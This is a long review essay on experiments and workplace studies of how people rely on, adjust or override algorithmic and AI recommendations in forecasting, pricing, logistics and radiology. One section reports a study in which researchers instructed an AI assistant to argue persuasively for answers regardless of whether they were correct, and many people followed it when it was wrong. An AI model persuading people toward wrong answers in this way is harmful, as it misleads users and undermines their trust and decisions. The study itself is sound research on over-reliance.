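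A company could copy this by capping adjustments at, say, 10% of the forecast. The cap would prevent the large, overoptimistic increases that caused most of the harm in the British records, but it would also block the most useful adjustments. In the street festival example, where the shop sold 145 drinks, a planner limited to 110 would still have forecast 35 too few. The participants in these experiments had no information that the model lacked, so the cap never blocked a correction of this kind. A company would need an exception for planners who can name the event that justifies a larger adjustment.

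Letting people adjust a system's output could also make them trust the system too much. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. When participants could have the model rewrite a plan from a chosen step, their average trust was 4.45 out of 7, versus 3.85 without this option. But they judged slightly fewer plans correctly, an average of 1.38 out of 2 instead of 1.52. With so few people, both differences could be due to chance. They still suggest that companies should measure decision quality as well as trust when they give users more control.

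### The same forecast with a different label

Many companies are replacing statistical software with systems that their vendors call AI, and the label could change how planners react. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, studied this with two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that moved from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one. In the laboratory, they varied whether participants read that the forecasts came from AI or from a model, and whether the forecasts were poor or improving.

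The label "AI" had no significant direct effect in the laboratory. Participants responded mainly to how well the system performed, lowering forecasts that had been too high and raising those that had been too low. At the retailer, by contrast, people made significantly larger adjustments to the AI's forecasts than to the old model's. In both settings, people adjusted less as the system improved, and they reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI.

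McKinley and colleagues explain this with signaling theory, which describes how people use visible signs to judge a quality they can't see. The label "AI" is a sign of high quality, so planners expect more from a system that has it and are more disappointed by a run of bad forecasts. This fits the earlier airline study, where people started with high confidence in the model and lost some of it after seeing its errors. The new experiments also show that people can treat two algorithms with the same record differently.

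The larger adjustments at the retailer are harder to interpret because the retailer changed the system as well as its name. Planners were new to the system, and Brau points out that a new technology can disturb planning routines that have settled over time. The planners may also have double-counted promotions out of habit, as the European grocer's planners did with weather and discounts. Any of these causes could produce larger adjustments without a general distrust of AI. Since the label alone had no direct effect in the laboratory, the change of system is probably a better explanation than the change of name. The stronger reaction to poor performance is more convincing because it appeared in both settings.

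A stronger reaction to an AI's errors is sometimes correct. Suppose the AI forecasts 100 units each week and the shop sells 80, 82, 78 and 81. The forecast is consistently too high, so a planner who quickly lowers it by 20 is right. If the shop instead sells 80, 118, 95 and 107, sales average 100 and the forecast has no bias. A planner who lowers it to 80 after the first week then misses by 38 in the second, instead of 18. The two cases look identical after one week. Planners who react more strongly will therefore correct real faults sooner but also adjust more often for random noise, and larger adjustments alone don't show which effect was stronger.

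The researchers recommend training planners to step in when they know of a special event that is missing from the system's data, such as a strike at a supplier. Telling planners in advance how large a new system's errors usually are might also help by setting realistic expectations. In the test-score experiments, though, even after learning its average error, most people still rejected a model they couldn't change.

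### Practice in a supply chain game

Planning a supply chain involves several connected decisions whose effects may take weeks to appear. Spiliotopoulou, van Jaarsveld and Tan built a game with these features for *Trust in AI Recommendations in Supply Chain Planning*. Players made seven decisions each round, such as how many electronic parts to buy and how many smartphones to assemble, without knowing future demand. The AI adviser was a neural network that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In an earlier trial, it had outperformed about 50 people who faced the same demand.

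The 150 participants were university students whose pay depended on performance and averaged about €21. Each played three games of ten rounds. One group never had the AI, one had it only in the second game, one only in the third, and one in both.

Participants with access to the AI changed at least one of the seven decisions in its plan in 50.3% of rounds, and only 13 of 116 always followed it. But they changed only 14% of individual decisions, with rates from about 9% for decisions about computers to 25% for purchases of electronics. A company that counted changed plans might therefore think its planners trusted the AI much less than if it counted changed decisions.

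Players scored lower in rounds where they departed further from the AI's plan. This doesn't prove that the departures caused the lower scores, since players who understood the game less well may have made bigger changes. To measure the cost of the changes, the researchers would need to calculate what the original plans would have earned, which they list as a next step. These were the average scores with and without the AI:

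| Group | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 22.6 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| Had the AI in games 2 and 3 | 23.1 | 26.2 | 25.6 |

The AI raised scores in the second game but not in the third, by which time players without it had nearly caught up through practice. Spiliotopoulou and colleagues conclude that the AI helped only less experienced players. But the AI's recommendations might still have raised scores in the third game if players had followed them exactly instead of changing them. No group was required to follow the AI, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

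Players also didn't seem to learn a lasting strategy from the AI. Those who had it only in the second game improved by 2.5 points between the first and third games, while those who never had it improved by 2.9. These scores depend partly on the demand each player happened to face, so small differences mean little. Still, the result is a reason for companies to be careful about treating an AI adviser as training for new planners.

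### Following an assistant that is always wrong

Planners can now discuss a decision with a language model, and people may find it harder to discount an argument than a number. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 two-choice questions on subjects like physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue as persuasively as it could for a given answer, whether or not it was correct.

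In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with the assistant. In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued against the student's own answer to a question they had been unsure about. When it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 95% of students switched to its answer. When it had been wrong in all four, 61% still switched, although this group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The researchers estimated that about 40% of all participants would have switched by chance.

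Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. People therefore didn't learn from the conversations alone to recognize bad advice. They relied heavily on the assistant at first, as in the experiments on algorithm appreciation, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. An AI also persuaded them more easily than a human adviser did, and a conversation persuaded them more easily than a bare statement of the answer.

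This is compatible with the finding that people abandon good models too quickly. Participants in those experiments saw the model's errors, while the assistant's errors were invisible unless someone revealed the right answer. Planners are therefore probably more prone to aversion with demand forecasts, which they can soon compare with sales, and to automation bias when a chatbot recommends a supplier. The comparison isn't exact, because an ordinary business assistant isn't instructed to deceive its user.

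### AI agents against human teams

An AI that makes the decisions itself avoids both problems if it decides well and consistently. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* tests this with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Each week, a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain. Deliveries take about two weeks, the players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Players often forget about beer that is already on its way and order too much. A small change in customer demand can then cause wild swings in the factory's orders, called the bullwhip effect.

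The researchers put a language model in each of the four roles and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students from 12 classes. In the best setup, the AI agents' costs were up to 80% lower than the student teams'. This setup used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with improved instructions, limits on orders and a central coordinator that shared data among the agents. Players of the standard game don't have that data, so some of the advantage may come from better information rather than better decisions.

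The choice of model mattered most. Many earlier models had costs about ten times those of the human teams, and two of them broke basic ordering rules more than a quarter of the time. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Even a model with a low average cost could occasionally do very badly, because its orders could vary widely when the researchers repeated a game with the same customer demand. The differences between runs grew from the retailer up to the factory, and from week to week. Limiting each agent's budget helped, since an agent that ran out of beer could no longer respond with an enormous order. Further training on simulated supply chains improved reliability more.

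None of this tests whether a person should oversee the agents, because nobody could override them. People in the Beer Game also have little private information to contribute. In the inventory control experiments mentioned earlier, people did improve on an AI's orders. Budget limits suggest one modest role for a planner, who could set bounds on the agents' orders and review only the orders that reach those bounds.

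### Students, small stakes and missing information

How well students substitute for planners depends on what an experiment measures. The Beer Game researchers cite earlier studies in which students and managers performed about equally well, so the student teams are probably a fair benchmark for ordering skill. Students and planners may differ more in their willingness to take advice, since the national security professionals gave advice much less weight than the online participants did. Experiments with students could therefore underestimate how often experienced planners override a system.

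The effect of small stakes is harder to predict. A participant who rejects a good model may lose a dollar, while a planner who does so may leave a company with a warehouse of unsold stock. Larger stakes could make planners check the system more carefully, or make them less willing to give up control. How participants are paid also matters. In one of their 2015 studies, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some of the 206 participants for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the right answer, and others only for forecasts within five. The easier target made people more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and fewer of them chose the model. A company that sets planners a lenient accuracy target might encourage overrides in the same way.

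In most of these experiments, the algorithm also had all the relevant data. That is a fair way to study algorithm aversion, but it makes overriding look less useful than it is when people have information the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, which gave some participants such information, are closer to a planner's situation.

Laboratory experiments also differ from planners' work in how much experience and time people have. Participants in the airline study saw ten results before deciding what they thought of the model, while a planner may see thousands in a year. The retailer's records suggest that planners use this experience, since they adjusted less as the system improved. But laboratory participants consider one forecast at a time and can give it their full attention, whereas the forecasters at the British retailer had about 22 seconds for each.

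## Experiments on complexity and explanation

Lee and See's advice to simplify algorithms assumes that people are more willing to follow a system they understand. Testing this requires separating three things that often change together when a company buys new forecasting software: how complex the system is, how much of it planners can see (its transparency), and how complex they think it needs to be for the task.

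Suppose a company forecasts milk sales with a plain average but has never told its planners, many of whom may imagine something more elaborate. Explaining the method would make the system more transparent without changing how it works. One planner may then think an average is adequate for milk, while another may lose respect for the software.

### Identical advice, different explanations

*The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on whether explaining an algorithm changes how people use its recommendations. The question arose after the four researchers, based in Cologne, built a tool that recommends spare parts stocks for an equipment manufacturer. The company explained the tool's principles to its planners because it expected them to follow the recommendations more. The planners appreciated the explanation, but nobody knew whether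 it changed what they did.

In the pilot, 541 students chose spare parts for bicycle repairs. In each of 15 rounds they saw 15 parts, each with a weight and a probability that the next repair would need it, and they had to stay within a weight limit. This is known as a knapsack problem. The students also saw the choices of an algorithm that ranked the parts by probability per unit of weight and picked from the top of the list. For example, it would rank a 2 kg part with a 20% chance of being needed (10% per kilogram) above a 6 kg part with a 30% chance (5% per kilogram). This shortcut doesn't always find the best solution, but it did in all 15 rounds.

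Students who got no explanation of the algorithm adopted its whole selection 76.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for students who got one. Those who got an explanation also rated the algorithm as less competent and less reliable. Yet about 95% of the 450 students the researchers surveyed in the same class said they would want to know how an algorithm worked.

In the main experiment, 509 online participants looked at a graph of demand over ten periods for each of ten products and forecast demand in the eleventh. They then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. Everyone saw the same ten forecasts, but one group learned only that they came from an algorithm. A second group learned that the algorithm averaged the previous ten periods. A third read about a neural network and saw the calculations needed to reproduce its forecast. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers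 had trained a network that gave the same forecasts as the average.

| | No explanation | Average explained | Neural network explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Complexity for the task (1 to 7, 4 is appropriate) | Not asked | 3.02 | 4.55 |
| Average error of final forecasts | 111 units | 135 units | 107 units |

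The group that understood the algorithm best relied on it least. This made its forecasts less accurate, because demand fluctuated around a constant level and the average was the best possible forecast. The algorithm's average error was 66 units, so even the group that relied on it most would have done much better by adopting its forecasts outright.

Participants had some reason to doubt the average, because nobody had told them that demand had no trend, and ten noisy points on a graph can easily appear to show one. Real demand often has a trend or a seasonal pattern. A planner who learns in June that the software forecasts ice cream sales by averaging the last ten weeks should rely on it less, and an explanation that leads them to do so improves the forecast.

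Among participants who received an explanation, those who rated the algorithm as simpler than appropriate gave its advice less weight, by about 15 percentage points for each point on the rating scale. Rating it as more complex than appropriate made no clear difference.

### What changed on publication

The Cologne researchers changed their conclusion as the project developed. The first version, *Keep It Mystic?* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2020), tested only a simple algorithm and found that explaining it reduced its use. The 2021 working paper added the neural network and concluded that the effect of an explanation depends on how complex the algorithm is. The published article, *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), concluded instead that the effect depends on whether the user thinks the algorithm is complex enough for the task.

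In a second forecasting experiment, the researchers told all participants at the start that demand fluctuated randomly around a constant level, and replaced the neural network with a regression method that tested for a trend. This time the three groups gave the advice similar weight, and their forecasts were about equally accurate. Knowing that there was no trend, participants had little reason to think an average was too simple. Those who still thought so gave it less weight, as in the first experiment.

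The practical advice also changed. The working paper warned managers about explaining simple algorithms, while the article warned them about explaining algorithms that users will consider too simple. Under the article's advice, a company could safely tell planners that it forecasts milk sales with an average, as long as it also shows them that these sales have no trend or seasonal pattern.

The difference between the groups may also have disappeared because participants without an explanation could probably guess how the algorithm worked once they knew that demand was stable. Their average self-rated understanding was 5.05, compared with 3.65 in the first experiment, so an explanation had less to add. The link between opinions and use is only a correlation. Participants rated the algorithm's complexity after making their final forecasts, and some may have justified ignoring its advice by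 calling it too simple.

The finding that excess complexity does no harm comes from participants who saw no sales figures until the end, and so had no chance to watch a complicated system fail. McKinley and colleagues found that people reacted more strongly to poor performance when forecasts came from AI, so planners who accept a neural network at first may be less patient with it after a month of poor forecasts.

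### Explaining how, why and how well

Explanations can cover different things. In Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, 609 online participants ran a simulated bread shop and ordered loaves each day without knowing how many customers would want. For 30 rounds, most of them could replace their own order with an AI's recommendation. How often they did so depended on what they knew about the AI:

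| Information about the AI | Rounds in which participants followed it |
|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 46.5% |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both why and how | 35.7% |
| Its total profit so far, next to the participant's own | 48.2% |

The decrease is fairly clear for people who learned both why and how, but it could be due to chance for those who got only the step-by-step explanation. Participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always following the AI, and only 52 of the 609 outperformed it. The researchers recruited one group, the people who saw the AI's profit, four months after the others, which makes comparisons with that group a little less reliable.

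Altintas and colleagues attribute the decrease to "computational overconfidence", meaning that people who had seen the calculation seemed to believe they could work out a better order themselves. The Cologne explanation is instead disappointment, in which people think less of the algorithm because it is simpler than they expected. An experimenter could distinguish the two by asking participants to rate their confidence in the algorithm and in themselves, as Dietvorst and colleagues did. Disappointment should lower confidence in the algorithm, while overconfidence should raise participants' confidence in themselves. In the Cologne pilot, students who received the explanation rated the algorithm as less competent, which supports disappointment but doesn't rule out overconfidence.

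If overconfidence is the problem, telling people how well they perform may help more than explaining the algorithm. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarizes 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) with 754 managers. Giving managers feedback on their own hiring performance raised the share who delegated the decision to an algorithm from 34% to 50%, while explaining the algorithm had little effect.

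The bread shop experiment also shows that trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. Some participants faced demand of between 450 and 550 loaves a day, and others between 50 and 950. Those with the more variable demand followed the AI more often (48% of rounds versus 38%) but trusted it less afterwards (3.8 out of 7 versus 4.8). They probably knew that they couldn't predict such demand themselves, but also saw that the AI's orders were badly wrong on many days.

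### Two algorithms at Tapestry

At Tapestry, the New York company behind the handbag brand Coach, product allocators decide how many of each item to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment there that compared how allocators responded to two algorithms. Brown describes both algorithms in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and data on promotions and holidays.

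Allocators could check the weighted average with a calculator. If a store sold 12 bags last week, 10 the week before and 5 the week before that, and the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, the weighted average is 10 bags. They couldn't check the machine-learning model this way, but they accepted its recommendations more often. When the two algorithms performed about equally well, allocators who overruled the average caused more stockouts and lower revenue.

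To find out why, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions, and identified two causes. The first was what they call overconfident troubleshooting: allocators invented explanations for why the average was wrong and then corrected it. In the example above, an allocator might decide that sales of 5 reflected a week of snow, and send 13 bags instead of 10. They could not do this with the machine-learning model. The second cause was that allocators knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, which reassured them when they were unsure.

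The experiment can't separate these causes. The two algorithms differed in how easily allocators could understand them, how complex they were, what data they used and how far colleagues had been involved, so comparing them measures only the combined effect of these differences. The interviews make both proposed causes plausible, but people often don't know what influenced their decisions. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the result to the two causes combined.

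Allocators may also have overruled the average more often than the machine-learning model because the average suited the work poorly. Just before a holiday, a three-week average recommends too few bags, and an allocator who knows the calendar has a good reason to send more. The model already accounts for the holiday, so allocators may have had less private information to add to it. This would not explain why overruling the average led to worse results. Allocators might have learned to distrust the average before holidays and then kept correcting it in ordinary weeks. The Cologne results suggest another cause, which is that allocators thought three weeks of sales was too little data.

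A better test would use a single algorithm. Tapestry could give all its allocators the machine-learning model's recommendations, explain the model to a random half of them, and separately tell a random half that colleagues had helped build it. Any difference between the groups would come from the explanation or from being told of their colleagues' help, because the recommendations would be the same.

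Other experiments suggest that people's involvement matters in its own right. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi ran a field experiment at a company that operates drinks vending machines. Workers were generally reluctant to follow the algorithm's advice on which products to stock, but became more willing once the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account. This could be because the advice felt more like their own, or because their forecasts made it better. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2025), also covered in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, participants estimated the prices of Airbnb rentals. They relied more on an algorithm when it was described as incorporating human expertise, especially if they received fixed pay. This experiment is better evidence that people value human involvement for its own sake, because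 it varied the algorithm's description.

Colleagues can also make people less willing to follow an algorithm. The same overview describes a field study by Liu and colleagues (2023) of a ride-hailing platform that recommended locations to its drivers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own experience of the place or with what other drivers did. Involving respected planners in a new system could therefore backfire if their colleagues see them overriding it.

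### A revenue figure at Zara

The software in the Zara study recommended clearance prices. According to Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, before the software existed, one manager in each country set these prices every week with a rule of thumb. The managers divided each product group's remaining stock by its sales in the previous week to estimate when it would run out. If the stock would outlast the sale, they usually cut the price. They also liked to merge groups by giving them the same price, since this left fewer prices to set.

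This rule can cost the company money. Suppose a country has 400 sweaters left at €30, sells 40 a week and has eight weeks to go. The stock would last ten weeks, so the rule requires a price cut. If cutting the price to €22 would sell all the sweaters, the company would earn €8,800. At €30 it would sell only 320 but earn €9,600, with 80 left over. The new software was designed to maximize revenue even if some clothes were left unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

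When Zara introduced the software more widely, however, managers often ignored it. In the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of its price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and only 46.4% in countries where a franchise partner ran them. When managers deviated, they typically cut a price that the software recommended keeping. They had no obvious financial reason to do this, since they earned more when revenue was higher.

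The records suggest managers were still using the old rule. Each additional week the stock would last made them about one percentage point more likely to override the recommendation. The software's screen may have encouraged this, because Zara had modeled it on the old weekly reports and it displayed stock and sales prominently. Some of the price cuts may also have reflected local knowledge. The pilot compared the software with the old way of setting prices, so it doesn't show whether any particular override was a mistake.

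The two groups of managers also responded differently to a more complex task. For every extra price they had to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, perhaps because they merged prices to reduce their work. Franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to do so, although the evidence is weaker, and may have been happier to leave difficult cases to the software. A company therefore can't assume that planners will rely more on a system as their workload grows.

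In summer 2011, Zara added a revenue score to the screen, calculated as the manager's clearance revenue so far divided by the full-price value of the initial stock. This had no clear effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. In summer 2012, Zara added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then increased by about 9.5 percentage points, relative to the change among managers of Zara's own stores.

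A manager may not know whether a score of 43, for example, is good, but seeing last year's 47 beside it shows that the score has worsened. Neither change explained how the software calculated its prices. Both drew attention to its goal, which in Lee and See's terms is information about purpose, not process. The bread shop experiment fits this distinction, since learning why the AI made its recommendations did no harm, while also learning how it made them reduced its use.

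The evidence for the second change is weaker than a randomized experiment would provide, because Zara changed the screen for every country at once. The comparison group, managers of Zara's own stores, also saw the new screen and had helped to design it. The true effect on franchise managers could be larger than 9.5 points if the change also affected the comparison group, or smaller if franchise managers were catching up for some other reason. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that the change did more than remind managers that the software existed, since the first change would have done that too.

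The increase was largest, at 15 points, among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least. Among the quarter who had followed it most, the figure fell by almost 5 points. Some of this pattern would appear without any change to the screen, because managers with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. The pattern alone therefore does not show that the display helped those who needed it most.

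Revenue scores were higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, as Zara had hoped, but many other things also changed in those three years. Managers still rejected more than 30% of the recommendations.

### Accepting more advice or choosing better

In the Cologne and bread shop experiments, participants would have done best by following the algorithm almost all the time, so an explanation that made them follow it less was harmful. At work, some recommendations are wrong, and the main argument for explanations is that they help people notice which ones.

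Suppose a planner reviews 100 recommendations, and that overriding a wrong one always corrects it while overriding a right one always spoils it. A persuasive explanation makes the planner accept more recommendations of both kinds. An informative one makes them accept more right recommendations and fewer wrong ones. The table gives the number of correct final decisions:

| Planner's behavior | 80 recommendations right | 50 recommendations right |
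|---|---|---|
| No explanation: accepts 70% of all recommendations | 62 | 50 |
| Persuasive explanation: accepts 90% of all recommendations | 74 | 50 |
| Informative explanation: accepts 80% of right ones and 40% of wrong ones | 76 | 70 |

When the system is good, the two explanations produce almost the same result, so a company might not notice that its planners had merely become more compliant. The difference appears when the system gets worse, for example after the market changes. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to include wrong recommendations and record how often people accept them, separately from how often they accept right ones.

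*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 participants, using models that made identical predictions, including some large mistakes. The models differed in how many inputs they used and whether participants could see their workings. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at anticipating its predictions, but they didn't follow it more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. This finding seriously weakens the argument that transparency helps people catch errors.

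More recent work suggests that people can catch errors without an explanation. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarizes a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which evaluators worked with an algorithm on loan applications. The experiment varied whether the algorithm disclosed its reasons and how much information the decision required. In all four combinations, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. They gained most when the evaluators noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's advice and used them to decide when to override it.

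Reasons could help people find such inconsistencies. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of low income, and the file contains a recent payslip for a high salary, the evaluator knows something is wrong. A rejection without a reason would be harder to question. But this works only when the evaluator has other information to check the reason against. Planners often have such information about promotions and large customers, but seldom about the thousands of ordinary products whose only record is their sales history.

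When people can't check the reasons for a recommendation, an explanation may just make it more persuasive. Conversations with a deliberately persuasive assistant had a similar effect in Jones and colleagues' experiments. An ordinary language model also produces fluent reasons for a supplier recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is good.

Explanations have increased reliance in some other settings. Altintas and colleagues cite studies of lie detection and medical diagnosis in which people relied more on a model when they knew more about it. They also cite a forecasting study by Goodwin and colleagues (2013), in which people could trust an explained forecast more without moving their own forecasts closer to it. A company that judged its explanations by a satisfaction survey could therefore think they had worked even if planners' decisions hadn't changed.

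The most promising explanations for planners may be those that help them tell when they know something the system doesn't. For example, a list of the data the system uses reduced error in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment. A planner who learns that the forecast already includes the weather and the discount, but not the street festival, knows to consider adjusting for the festival. The step-by-step explanations in the bread shop experiment couldn't help in this way because participants had no private information to add.

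*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) suggests that some decision-makers may prefer AI systems that don't show their reasoning, especially when money and morals are at stake. A planner who never sees the reasons for a recommendation can't be expected to have noticed that they were bad. In a company that holds planners responsible for noticing bad reasons, they might accept more recommendations from an opaque system without trusting it any more than a transparent one.

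## Interviews and case studies from workplaces

In *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, Fahse and Schmitt (2023) analyzed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions at a bakery business over 69 months, during which the company introduced an AI system. The staff soon began to rely on the AI's forecasts, and errors fell. But when people overrode the AI, they made the forecasts less accurate overall.

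*When We Know More than AI Can Tell* (Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold, 2025) combined almost a million forecasting decisions with interviews at a bakery chain in Central Europe, probably the same company. It found that the bakers overruled forecasts deliberately, using sensory information the system lacked and acting on motives that mattered to them as craftspeople but made little sense in terms of efficiency. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 60 rye loaves, and a baker makes 70 so that regular customers don't find an empty shelf at closing time. If the shop sells 60, the records show an error of ten loaves but not that the baker expected the leftovers and thought them worthwhile.

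A baker can give an honest reason for an override that still costs the company money, so the interviews don't disprove the result from the records. The bakers' reasons do affect how the company should respond. Training could help a baker who misjudges how rain affects sales, but it won't help one who disagrees with the company about how full a shelf should look in the evening.

### Trust after years of use

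*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, in some cases since its introduction. Most laboratory participants, by comparison, use an algorithm for an hour or less. The interviewees included truck drivers, and the logistics company DB Schenker supported the interview study.

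The experts pointed out the system's faults, yet their trust in it had grown over time. In the airline experiment, however, people lost confidence in a model after seeing ten of its results. Long experience may explain the difference, because people learn which mistakes a system makes and how to work around them. In Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), familiarity with an AI system also made people more tolerant of its errors, though Kahr warns that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

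Karamshetty, Kyung and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust under Pressure* that food-delivery drivers who had an accident while using an AI dispatch system were less likely to use it afterwards, unless they had already used it a lot.

Some of this growth in trust may have occurred without anyone changing their opinion, because sceptical users left. A planner who never came to trust the system may have changed jobs before the researchers arrived, and a driver who disliked the dispatch system may have stopped using it early. The remaining users would then be unusually tolerant. Interviewing people who left, or interviewing the same people repeatedly from the day the system arrives, would help researchers check this.

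Kahr and colleagues report that frequent efforts to improve the planning system disrupted the experts' trust. These changes, together with inconsistencies in the system, made it harder for the experts to understand and control. Suppose the system allows 30 minutes for unloading at a warehouse where it takes 45, and a planner has learned to add 15. If the developers correct the figure without telling anyone, the planner will still add 15 minutes and schedule 60. The correction then makes the final schedule worse, and the planner no longer knows which of their other adjustments are out of date.

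A company could reduce this problem by releasing improvements in batches, with a note on what has changed, although known faults would then remain for longer. It should also be careful when scoring planners' adjustments just after an update, because a sudden drop in the value of those adjustments may only mean that planners haven't yet unlearned their old corrections.

### Overriding a correct plan

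The experts considered the system trustworthy overall, but they sometimes overrode its correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. Whether such an override is a mistake depends on whose goal the company uses to judge it.

Suppose the cheapest plan for Friday costs €1,000 but gives one driver a fourth late finish in a week. The dispatcher instead chooses a €1,040 plan that avoids the late finish. If the system optimizes only for cost, this override counts as a €40 mistake.

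But the company also loses money when drivers quit. If replacing a driver costs €8,000 and another late finish raises the chance that this driver quits by 1 percentage point, the late finish has an expected cost of €80, and the override saves the company €40 overall. If the increase is below half a percentage point, the override loses money, and probably nobody at the company knows the figure that precisely. The dispatcher may therefore be right to consider a cost missing from the system's goal, but overestimate it and override the system when following it would have been better for the company.

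This calculation includes the driver's evening only as money saved. A company might decide that it owes drivers reasonable hours even if they are easy to replace, and accept the €40 as it accepts the cost of safety equipment. Management should make that decision, because an individual dispatcher may protect the drivers they like and give the late finishes to someone else. To check for this, the company would need to compare how each driver fared under the dispatcher's changes.

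If dispatchers often override the system for the same reason, the company can build that reason into it, for example by limiting each driver to three late finishes a week. Van Donselaar and colleagues similarly turned supermarket managers' ordering habits into a rule. But a driver may tell a dispatcher about a sick parent without wanting the employer to have a record of it, so it's useful to allow some overrides even when the system has a well-chosen goal.

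### Three hospital departments

At an American teaching hospital, the results from AI tools often differed from radiologists' own judgments and never came with an explanation. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments, starting in January 2019. Over ten months they spent more than 500 hours observing, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

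One department looked for lung cancer and another for breast cancer. The third estimated bone age, a measure of skeletal development, in children with delayed growth or puberty. All three used neural networks that had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests.

The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result. In most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, the two differed, and this made the radiologists less certain than before. What they did next depended on the department:

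| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Detailed CT scans, viewable from several angles | Mammograms, sometimes with ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| Workload | High | Over 100 patients a day, less than three minutes each | Seven or eight evaluations a day, plus 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
| Uncertainty before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Lower |
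| Usual response when the AI disagreed | Investigated, and regularly changed the diagnosis | Took a quick look, then ignored the AI | Looked at the same images again and rarely changed the estimate |

When the AI marked a spot that a lung specialist had passed over, the specialist zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighboring images and compared earlier scans. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks this way, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices". The checks gave the radiologist separate evidence about whether the AI's result was right, though they didn't reveal how the AI had reached it.

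Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why only the lung specialists did this consistently. The lung specialists' tool helped with a task they found hard, spotting small nodules among hundreds of similar-looking white circles. Their scans also gave them more to investigate, and they were under less extreme time pressure than the breast specialists. The breast specialists struggled most with deciding whether an abnormality was malignant, and an unexplained mark gave them little help with that.

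The bone age specialists had almost nothing new to check. Their tool also reported ages like 11 years and 8 months, while they worked in whole years and couldn't see how anyone could be so precise. The study covered only three departments, which differed in many ways, so it can't establish which of these reasons mattered most.

An explanation might have helped the bone age specialists. Two of them wondered whether their tool was using the wrist bones, in which case they might have disagreed with it. Software already existed that could highlight the parts of the X-ray the tool's algorithm used for each result, but the hospital hadn't installed it. With that software, a specialist could have discounted results that depended on the wrist.

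A stable system wasn't enough to make people use it either. American regulators must approve any change to an approved medical AI tool before it takes effect, so the radiologists, unlike the logistics experts, had a tool that stayed the same while they learned how it behaved. Two of the three departments still rarely used its results.

Lebovitz and colleagues had no data on long-term health outcomes, so they could not tell which department served its patients best. The breast specialists may have been right to ignore a tool that marked many harmless spots, but they may also have missed chances to spare patients further tests. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about an area that the AI hadn't marked, and a colleague later judged the area benign.

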